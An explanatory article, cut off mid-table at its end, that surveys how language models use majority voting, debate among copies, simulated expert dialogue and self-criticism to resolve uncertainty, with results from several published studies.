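# Self-play and simulated internal debate as ways for language models to resolve uncertainty

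## What it means for a language model to argue with itself

In self-play and simulated internal debate, a large language model works through a question it is unsure about by setting several answers, or several voices, against one another. The model may write the whole argument as one text, or an engineer may run several copies of it and pass their answers to one another. The argument can take place when a user asks the question, or earlier, during training, when developers use the outcome to adjust the model. Researchers hope for answers that are right more often, or at least for a better idea of which answers to trust. They disagree about how much of the benefit comes from the arguing, because an argument also gives the model more attempts and more computation, and extra attempts help even without any argument.

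### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes in tokens, units of about a word or part of one. At each step, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. In a process called sampling, the software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Early draws matter a good deal because all the later text builds on them. After a mistake in a calculation, for example, the rest of the text continues from the wrong number.

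Language models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI lab Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it adds, a different order can produce a very slightly different sum, which caused the responses to vary. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

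### Chance, missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A language model's answers to the same question can differ because of random sampling, gaps in the model's knowledge or ambiguity in the question. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) separates these three causes. Its example of pure chance is a trivia question about who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on The Addams Family. Google's Gemma 3 27B always gave the correct answer, "John Astin", when the software took the most likely token, but it sometimes gave "Ted Cassidy" under random sampling.

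*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives good examples of the other two. When a model was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some of its answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. The question is ambiguous, so both answers are defensible. On a multiple-choice question about the energy changes in a flashlight, the model's ten answers split five to five. One side was wrong because it described the battery as storing electrical energy rather than chemical energy.

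An older scheme divides uncertainty into "aleatoric", which comes from randomness in the world or the data, and "epistemic", which comes from ignorance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which extra information never yields a better forecast than 50%. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models. That seems right for self-play and internal debate, since the sources of uncertainty respond so differently to further thought.

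Asking a model the same question several times and counting its answers deals with chance variation, but ambiguity is harder to resolve. A model that thinks longer may notice that a question has two readings, and may answer both, but only the asker knows which one was meant. When Nan and colleagues clarified the wording and sampled again, disagreement among the answers fell sharply on the questions they had diagnosed as ambiguous and barely changed where the problem was missing knowledge.

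If a model never learned a fact in training, no discussion will produce it, and the fact has to be looked up. The flashlight question is more hopeful. Half the answers had the battery right, so the model had the relevant knowledge, and an exchange that brought it out might have corrected the other half. Argument probably has the best chance of helping with questions like this. The sources of uncertainty can be hard to separate, though. Taparia and colleagues point out that an ambiguous prompt also spreads the model's probabilities over more answers, which makes its choice of answer look more random.

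### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

"Resolving" uncertainty can mean improving a model's accuracy, consistency or calibration. A more accurate model gets more answers right, and a more consistent one gives the same answer more often when someone repeats the question. In a well-calibrated model, confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

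Nan and colleagues compared asking a model to state its confidence as a number with measuring how much its repeated samples agree. For Llama 3 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the error was 0.585 with stated confidence and 0.139 with agreement among samples. Disagreement between a model's answers is therefore informative about its mistakes.

A language model can give the same answer consistently and still be wrong. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, Gemma 3 27B consistently answered "The Gangster", but the correct answer is "The Kentuckian". Taparia and colleagues concede that the phrase "first movie" is a little ambiguous, though "The Gangster" is still wrong by the test's answer key. They also sorted trivia questions by how much the answers varied under rewording and under repeated sampling. Even in the group with the least variation of both kinds, 17% of the answers were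 wrong.

It is less clear how well disagreement flags errors in mathematics. Both teams tested a version of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and scored disagreement as a signal of error on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nan and colleagues got 0.891, while Taparia and colleagues got 0.533. The lower figure deserves less weight because Taparia and colleagues marked answers by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answer, which is a poor way to check arithmetic.

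### The majority vote

The simplest way to use several answers is to take a majority vote, which involves no argument. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, called *self-consistency*. The software samples several complete solutions, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. The idea is that correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that, with forty samples per problem, the method raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

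If a question has two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability 0.6, a majority vote of five samples is right when at least three of them are. The probability of this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 (for exactly three, four and five right samples), or 68%. With 101 samples, it rises to about 98%. If each sample is right with probability 0.4 instead, a vote of five is right 32% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2% of the time.

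So voting amplifies whatever lean the model already has. Suppose a model has a 0.6 chance of answering each question correctly on half of a test and a 0.4 chance on the other half. Its average score is 50% whether it answers once or takes a majority vote of 5 or 101 answers. Voting makes its answers far more consistent, but on half the test they become consistently wrong.

With more than two possible answers, the right answer can win the vote with a probability below one half, as long as it is more probable than each wrong answer. If it has probability 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, forty samples will contain about twelve correct answers and about four of each mistake, so the vote will usually succeed. Voting removes only the randomness in sampling, so more samples won't help if the model's most probable answer is wrong. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional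 Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as an estimate of the model's distribution of answers, in which more samples bring the vote closer to the most probable answer and accuracy stops rising once the vote gets there.

An argument could in principle do more than a vote, because it can change the probability that each answer is right. If one answer exposes a bad step in another, that probability may rise from 0.4 to 0.6. A fluent but mistaken answer can lower it. Three copies that each answer once and revise twice write nine answers, so their argument should be compared with a vote of nine. If each of those nine independent answers has a 0.6 chance of being right, the vote is right 73% of the time. The vote also takes less computation, because none of its samples has to read the others. A budget-matched comparison accounts for this by giving each method the same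 number of samples or tokens.

### Four ways to arrange the argument

In a *simulated dialogue* one model writes several speakers or viewpoints within a single text. A prompt may ask for this, but Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, report similar exchanges in the reasoning traces of models whose prompts did not request them. (A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding success, to write a long trace first.)

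In *debate among copies*, several running instances of a model, called debaters, answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own, as in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each pass of reading and revising is called a round. The initial answers are independent draws, as the vote's arithmetic requires, but the revised ones are not. If five debaters agree after a round, they may have found the flaw in a bad answer, or four of them may have copied the fifth. Giving up an answer merely because others gave a different one is called *conformity*, and it looks the same as persuasion if we see only the final tally.

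In *debate before a judge*, two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and neither has to concede. A person or another model reads the exchange and picks a side, so the result depends on whether true claims are easier to defend to that judge than false ones.

*Self-play* in training is meant to improve the model, and it need not settle any question a user has asked. The model plays a game against itself or a copy, and developers use the results as a training signal, much as chess and Go programs improved by playing themselves. If this works, the model is more likely to answer hard questions correctly later, and it may not need a debate to do so.

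### Human precedents

The phrase "society of mind", common in this literature, comes from Marvin Minsky's 1986 book of that name. In the *Prologue*, Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, or agents, each too simple to need any thought of its own, and that intelligence comes from the way they are joined. Du and colleagues cite the book as their inspiration, but the likeness is loose. Their debaters are whole language models, all alike, whereas Minsky's agents are mindless and specialised. Minsky's agents also don't settle their differences by discussion. Under his Principle of Non-Compromise, reproduced in MIT's *Glossary of Terms* for the book, an agent whose subordinates stay in conflict loses ground to its competitors, until other agents take control.

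A closer precedent is *Why do humans reason?* (2011), in which the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and judging arguments in conversation. Much of their evidence compares people reasoning alone with people reasoning in groups. In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing 4, E, 7 and K, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. About 10% of people get this right alone, compared with 80% in groups that could discuss it. Transcripts show that most group members changed their minds only after an argument had convinced them.

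People reasoning alone mostly justify their first intuition, and they are much better at finding fault with a claim when it comes from someone else. This suggests that a model might criticise an answer more effectively when the answer is attributed to another speaker. But Mercier and Sperber also report that discussion among people who already agree tends to strengthen their shared view, and copies of one model will often agree from the start.

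Psychologists have also tested whether averaging one person's guesses improves accuracy, as averaging guesses from a crowd can. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The second guesses were less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. Averaging reduced the mean squared error of the first guess by about 8% when the second came immediately and by about 18% when it came three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and confirmed the benefit, with reductions of about 8% and 10%. Their evidence that waiting helps was mixed.

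Averaging works best when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average to 115, which is no better than picking one at random, while 110 and 80 average to 95. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tried to produce such pairs with a method they called *dialectical bootstrapping*. They had 101 students in Basel date 40 historical events. Half then guessed again. The others had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate on that basis. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points for students who just guessed again and by 4.1 for those who used the dialectical method. Averaging a student's guess with that of another student chosen at random reduced it by 7.1.

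Plain repetition corresponds roughly to resampling a model, and the dialectical instruction to making it argue. A second copy of the same model has the same training and blind spots, so it is not much like another student. Averaging one person's guesses also helps only up to a point. In the data that Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* discusses, the error seemed to level off at about half its original size, whereas averaging across different people brought it close to zero.

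The advantage of the dialectical instruction over plain repetition is in doubt. Chris White and John Antonakis reanalysed the Basel data in 2013 and found that students who merely guessed again had repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with 1% in the dialectical group. The difference in gains disappeared when they used a measure of accuracy that did not depend on such repeats. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig defended their measure, arguing that reluctance to change an answer is a real psychological fact and part of what the method is meant to overcome. However, they accepted that the advantage depends on how one measures accuracy.

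## Copies of one model that read and revise each other's answers

Research on debate among copies of one model largely grew out of the procedure that Du and colleagues published in 2023. The procedure works with any model that takes in and returns text, and uses nearly the same prompts for every kind of question.

The software puts the question to three copies of a model in separate conversations, and each copy writes out its reasoning and an answer. The software then pastes the other two replies, including their reasoning, into each copy's conversation, with instructions to treat them as additional information and give an updated answer. This step can be repeated any number of times, and at the end the software returns the most frequent answer. Du and colleagues count the independent answers as the first round, so in their standard setting of three debaters and two rounds, each copy gives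 one answer and one revision, for six answers in all.

This is a debate only in a loose sense, since the prompt doesn't assign anyone a side. Small changes in the prompt's wording affect how readily the copies come to agree. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, one version of the prompt asked for an update based on the others' opinions, and 96.1% of the copies agreed after three rounds. A version that called those opinions "additional advice" produced 92.3% agreement and better final accuracy.

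### One question, two revisions

In one published example, two debaters had to find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Debater 2 calculated 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and 595 gems in total. Debater 1 called the number of rubies x and wrote the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35), which subtracts the 35 in the wrong place. That gave a total of 3x + 105 with x still unknown, so it tried a few values and chose 40 rubies, for a total of 225 gems.

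After reading the other solution, debater 1 redid the subtraction and accepted that there were 140 rubies. It also noticed that the 225 solution had subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds, but kept that mistake, which gave 245 emeralds and a total of 560. Debater 2 read the 225 solution and kept its answer of 595. In the next revision, debater 1 switched to 595, writing only that it agreed with the other solution.

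The first change looks like persuasion, because debater 1 corrected a particular step. The second may be conformity, since the reply that came with it didn't mention the emeralds. With the standard two rounds, this debate would have ended split between 560 and 595.

### The six tasks

Three of the tasks tested reasoning: sums with six random numbers, GSM8K, and choosing a good move in a grandmaster chess game, as scored by the chess program Stockfish. The other three tested factual accuracy. Copies wrote short biographies of computer scientists, answered questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects), and named a legal chess move. The model was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In self-reflection, a single copy checked its own answer once. The majority vote used six independent answers, to match the six in the debate.

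| Task | One answer | Self-reflection | Vote of six | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Good chess move (Stockfish score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess move (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

These scores are now out of date. Even at the time, GPT-4 scored 82% on MMLU with a single answer per question, well above three debating copies of GPT-3.5. Debate still helped GPT-4, which scored 88% on MMLU with debate and 84% with a vote. On the competition problems in MATH, it scored 56% with debate and 45% with a vote.

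Most of the tests had only 100 questions, so debate's four-point lead over the vote on GSM8K or MMLU could easily be luck. But Du and colleagues ran two further sets of GSM8K problems, and debate beat the vote by five and eight points. Debate also scored higher on every other task where they could take a vote. The lead was probably real in their set-up, but whether debate helps more generally was later disputed, as the title of *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) indicates.

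When the copies saw only each other's final answers, debate scored 81.6% on GSM8K, about the same as the vote, and 63.0% on MMLU, lower than the vote. This is the best evidence that the content of the exchange mattered, since most of debate's advantage over voting seems to have come from the copies reading each other's reasoning.

Debate can also produce an answer that no copy gave at first. When asked for 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18, three copies answered 378, −351 and −357. After one revision, two of them gave the correct answer, −293, and the third gave 19. A vote on the first three answers could not have returned −293. However, a revision is also a fresh attempt at the calculation, and a fourth independent copy might have got it right without reading the others' answers. The paper also includes debates that ended on a wrong answer.

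Extra attempts helped a lot on arithmetic, where a vote over 50 answers scored 92%, up from 75% with six. Ten debaters who each revised once scored 96%. They wrote only twenty answers in total, but also had to read one another's. On MMLU, the larger vote stayed at 67%, while the ten debaters scored 71%. One would expect this pattern if voting removes only sampling noise.

### Does debate remove doubtful facts?

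Du and colleagues also claim that debate reduces false statements about facts the model is unsure of. They say this is because copies tend to give different versions of an uncertain fact, then leave the fact out after reading each other's conflicting answers.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. In one example, two copies had to name the country where the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born. One answered Spain and the other Cuba, and after the exchange both answered Cuba, which the paper marks as correct. Both copies credited "further research", though they had only each other's answers to consult. Du and colleagues note that in such cases the copies always converge on one answer, but not always the right one. The uncertain fact also stayed in the answer, so the example shows the copies agreeing on it rather than removing it.

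The method does less well in the paper's biography example. One copy wrote that David S. Johnson had won the 2013 Turing Award, which went to Leslie Lamport. The opening lines of the other copy's biography didn't make this claim. After reading that biography, the first copy added the Knuth Prize from it but kept the Turing Award. A doubtful award disappeared from the second copy's opening lines, but the paper prints only the first three lines of each biography, so the award may still appear further down.

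The rise in the biography score, from 66.0% to 73.8%, is also hard to interpret. ChatGPT judged whether the generated text was consistent with each fact in a reference biography. In the code that Du and colleagues released, a verdict of "uncertain" doesn't count either way. A copy can therefore raise its score by dropping a wrong date, without adding anything true, which fits the claim. But the scoring doesn't catch an invented award if the reference doesn't discuss awards, so it can't be used to establish whether debate removes inventions in general.

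When asked directly, the copies expressed high confidence in all their answers, even those they disagreed on. Yet they changed uncertain answers quickly and were very hard to talk out of facts that they had all given independently. Du and colleagues suggest that how easily a model is persuaded might serve as a measure of its confidence.

Agreement between copies is a poor guide to whether their answer is correct. When copies of the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, debated MMLU questions, they reached 100% agreement but were right 47.7% of the time. Copies of the base model, which lacks the human-feedback training that makes chat models agreeable, reached only 74.3% agreement.

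### Debaters told to disagree

In this procedure, an error that every copy makes may go unchallenged. Liang, He and colleagues (*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, 2023) designed a version for questions where the obvious answer is wrong. They studied a failure of self-reflection they called *degeneration of thought*, in which a model that is confident of an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects further, even if the answer is wrong. To show this, they had models reflect alone or debate for five rounds and marked by hand whether each step disagreed with the one before. Models that reflected alone seldom disagreed with themselves.

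In their main example, GPT-3.5 had to work out how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. It divided one circumference by the other and answered three. When asked to reflect, it said it had used the correct formula and answered three again. The correct answer is four, because the centre of the small circle travels around a path with four times the small circle's radius.

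In the debate version, one copy gives its view, and another is told that it disagrees and must give its own reasons and answer. On the circle puzzle, the opposing copy pointed out that the first had ignored the extra turn from going around the large circle. A third copy acts as judge and ends the debate after any round in which it decides the debaters have found the correct solution. If they haven't by the third round, it picks an answer from the whole exchange. All the copies ran at temperature 0, so the opposition came from the instructions, and random sampling contributed little.

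On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with a plain answer, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate. The majority vote may have been a weak baseline, because the paper doesn't report how many answers were sampled and reports running the experiments at temperature 0, where repeated answers barely differ. The debate generated about two and a half times as many tokens as a single step-by-step answer.

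The other main test was translating ambiguous Chinese sentences. One literally describes "eating up" an enemy division, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated it that way. In the debate, the opposing debater proposed "eliminate", and the judge chose it in the second round. On sentences with ambiguous words like this one, professional translators rated GPT-3.5's translations 3.14 out of 5 on average without debate and 3.78 with it. GPT-4 averaged 3.41.

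Translations were best when the debaters were told they need not fully agree. They got worse when the debaters had to dispute every point or continue after the judge would have stopped the debate. Translators' ratings also fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues read about a tenth of the debates and concluded that the debaters lost track of each other's views as the text grew longer.

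When Du and colleagues ran this method on their own tasks, it did worse than a single answer, scoring 51.5% on arithmetic, 61.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% on MMLU. This is probably because telling a model to disagree helps only when the first answer is likely to be wrong. GPT-3.5 got about three quarters of the trick questions wrong but about three quarters of the GSM8K problems right, so on GSM8K the opponent usually had to attack a correct answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues report a small gain from their method on GSM8K, from 70.2% to 73.8%. Each team found its own method better, and differences in how the two teams ran Liang's method may explain some of the gap.

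### Ending by vote or by consensus

Du and colleagues ended debates by counting answers, while Liang and colleagues asked a judge. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven other ways to end a debate. Each debate began with three copies of Llama 3 taking on expert roles suited to the question, such as doctor or scientist. Under the three consensus rules, the discussion stopped once more than half, more than two thirds or all of the copies agreed. Under the four voting rules, the copies talked for three rounds and then chose among their final solutions by casting single votes, ranking the solutions, dividing points between them or approving as many as they liked. On MMLU, 59% of the debates that used approval voting ended without a decision, because the copies tended to approve everything.

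Voting did better than consensus on reasoning tasks, by 13.2 percentage points, and worse on knowledge tasks, by 2.8. Each figure is an average over three tests for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The table gives the results for each test, along with those for the 70-billion-parameter version. Its first three tests are the knowledge tasks, and its voting figures leave out approval voting.

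| Test | 8B: one step-by-step answer | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: one step-by-step answer | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
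| StrategyQA (several-step questions) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The evidence for voting on reasoning tasks is weaker than the average suggests. Voting and consensus did equally well on StrategyQA. Voting was far ahead on the murder mysteries because the small model failed to follow the prompt when it answered alone or under consensus, and the gap disappeared with the larger model. That leaves voting's lead on SQuAD 2.0, and even there consensus did better on questions that the passage didn't answer. With the larger model, consensus also lost its lead on MMLU, and a single step-by-step answer beat both kinds of debate on four of the six tests.

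Debates that ended by consensus took 1.42 rounds on average, and those that ended by vote took 3.38. In a separate test on StrategyQA, more debaters tended to raise accuracy, but more rounds before the vote slightly lowered it. Du and colleagues had found that more debaters and more rounds both helped on arithmetic.

In the basic set-up, one copy wrote a draft and the others responded to it. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that the others mostly polished the draft and seldom offered their own answers. When every copy had to write its own solution first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. It rose by 7.4 points when the copies also stopped conversing and only saw one another's previous solutions before revising, a procedure very close to the one Du and colleagues used in 2023.

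## One model writing several voices or criticising its own answer

Simulated dialogue, in which one model writes every speaker's lines, is easier to run than debate among copies of a model because no software has to pass answers between conversations. The model can also invent speakers to suit the question.

### Experts that the model picks itself

*Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduced *solo performance prompting*. The method uses the same prompt for every task, telling the model to name participants who could help and then have them work together until they reach a solution. A participant called "AI Assistant" always leads the discussion, and the model chooses the others. When GPT-4 had to write a story that mentioned the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album, it added a "Jay Chou Fan", who supplied the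 title. The participants first share what they know. The assistant then drafts an answer, and the others criticise it until they all approve.

The prompt includes two sample discussions that the researchers wrote. In one, the assistant has to make 24 from 6, 12, 1 and 1. Its first attempt comes to 36, its second uses a 4 that it wasn't given, and its third comes to 12. A "Math Expert" rejects each one and finally suggests a change that leads to 6 × (1 + 1) + 12. The scripted expert catches every wrong answer, but a model playing both parts may well accept one.

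Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, GPT-4 wrote stories that had to include the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and the score was the share of correct answers that appeared. In the second, based on the word game Codenames, it gave a one-word hint for certain words on a list, then had to use the hint to pick those words out of the list. The third was a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house.

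| GPT-4's method (scores in %) | Story, five questions | Story, ten questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Step-by-step answer | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| Self-criticism and one revision | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Solo performance prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

The personas' advantage on stories was larger with ten questions than with five, and with one question every method did about equally well. So the personas may have helped GPT-4 attend to every part of a long task more than they helped it recall individual facts. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4 solved about five more of the 200 puzzles with personas than by answering step by step. The comparison also leaves out a majority vote.

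Wang and colleagues argue that specific personas matter. When GPT-4 could use only "AI Assistant" and "Expert", its score on the five-question stories fell to 72.9%. But this average combines runs with and without an opening message describing the model as an assistant that helps people find information. With that message, GPT-4 stopped before finishing the task in 18 of 100 cases. Without it, GPT-4 scored 79.6% with the fixed personas and 79.8% with personas it chose itself. With ten questions, the scores were 81.3% and 84.2%, so the choice of personas probably made a small difference at most.

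GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B didn't benefit from the method. Llama 2 often listed the participants and then stopped, as if the user were supposed to write the discussion. Newer small models follow such instructions better but may still gain little. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, tried the method with Qwen3 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It solved 84.7%, compared with 83.7% for a vote over five answers and 83.5% for a single step-by-step answer. The lead over the vote is less than two problems, and the discussion used 846 tokens per problem, compared with 502 for the vote. They also report no gain for GPT-4o mini, but five of the method's six scores with that model exactly match those for step-by-step answers, which may be a copying error.

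### Training a model to reason in dialogue

Kim and colleagues reported that some reasoning models write dialogue without being asked. In *DialogueReason*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to do so. They thought that a model reasoning in the usual monologue may apply one strategy to everything, or keep dropping a promising line of thought to try another. To test for both weaknesses, they combined up to ten unrelated questions in a single prompt. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 74.4% of the 2024 AIME competition problems when given one at a time and 26.7% when given ten at a time. In one published example, it answered the first of five questions and ignored the rest.

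The researchers then trained QwQ to set up a scene and characters and reason through their conversation, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that makes rewarded text more probable while limiting how far each update can change the model. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the answer key. They also trained a base model not previously trained to reason. In one of its traces, a group of experts discusses a question in a "Quantum Café", and a new cast discusses the next one in a "Theoretical Physics Hall".

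The table compares the original QwQ with the version trained for dialogue. The overall score covers AIME, MATH and GPQA.

| Questions per prompt | Overall: monologue (%) | Overall: dialogue (%) | AIME: monologue (%) | AIME: dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1 | 86.9 | 74.4 | 73.1 |
| 3 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 58.1 | 64.0 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 47.7 | 58.8 |
| 10 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 26.7 | 37.7 |

Dialogue slightly lowered accuracy on single questions. Its advantage came from keeping several problems apart, much as solo performance prompting did best on stories with many trivia questions. This is useful but different from resolving doubt about one answer. Some of the gain may also come from the extra training, which Shu and colleagues didn't give to a monologue version of QwQ.

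They also claim that dialogue is easier to read. Changes of speaker mark the stages of the reasoning, and writing for a listener may encourage clearer explanations. A user could also choose the characters or join the conversation. The readability claim is plausible, but they didn't test it on readers. The version of QwQ in the table kept writing in a monologue style within each character's turn, so the more natural conversations came from the other model.

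### A simulated panel of physicians

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses a simulated discussion to decide what information to look for. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system receives a short summary of a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model holds the case file and reveals only what the system asks for. If the file doesn't include a requested test, this model invents a result that fits the case.

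A single model plays all five doctors on the panel:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
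- Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

In one case, a 63-year-old woman had breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. The panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. Dr. Challenger pointed out that signs of bone disease would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain white blood cells, but agreed to start with a cheap blood test for IgG4. The result was normal, so the panel put Erdheim-Chester first and ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays, both of which supported that diagnosis. The panel changed its mind because of the blood test, but the discussion helped by settling in advance what each result would mean.

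On its own, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly, with tests and visits costing an average of $7,850 per case. When it played the panel, it diagnosed 81.9% correctly at an average of $4,735. Only the reduction in cost was statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy from playing the panel. The best result, 85.5% at $7,184, came from running several panels independently and having another panel choose the final diagnosis. Nori and colleagues compare this with a single run of o3, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the additional attempts.

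The savings are also hard to credit to the five characters, because the prompt for o3 alone was very short and didn't mention cost, while the panel had a member whose whole job was to save money. A fairer comparison would have given o3 the same advice without the characters.

Later tests by the developers of a rival system did not reproduce the savings either. In *GraphDx*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran MAI-DxO on 200 cases based on medical exam questions. With DeepSeek-V3, the panel was more accurate than the model alone, but its tests cost $2,460 per case, compared with $1,062 for the model alone. With Llama 3.3, the panel's average score was only 5.38 out of 10, which Tan and colleagues attribute to instructions too complex for a weaker model. The panel may have saved money with o3 mainly because o3 orders so many tests when used alone.

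### Criticising and revising an answer

In the simplest internal debate, a model writing in one voice answers a question, looks for problems in its answer and then answers again. Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that this made the models of the time less accurate. GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one revision and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one revision cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%.

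Earlier experiments had found large gains because the researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop. When the first answer was right, they did not ask the model to revise it. Under those conditions, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. Without the key, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was correct. Asking a model to criticise its answer can also push it towards changing that answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out a $75 yogurt bill, then wrote that it had made a mistake when the prompt told it to find problems. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 46.5% with a similar prompt, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify whether its answer was correct.

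Some apparent gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, a model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them. GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after self-criticism. When Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction, it covered 81.8% at first, and self-criticism then lowered coverage to 75.1%. The same problem affects the comparison between MAI-DxO and o3 alone.

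Newer models do better, at least on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback, and the table shows three of them. In the satisfiability problems, a model has to find true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions. Gemini Pro was version 2.5 for Humanity's Last Exam and a preview of version 3 for the other tests.

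| Test (accuracy in %, before → after revision) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
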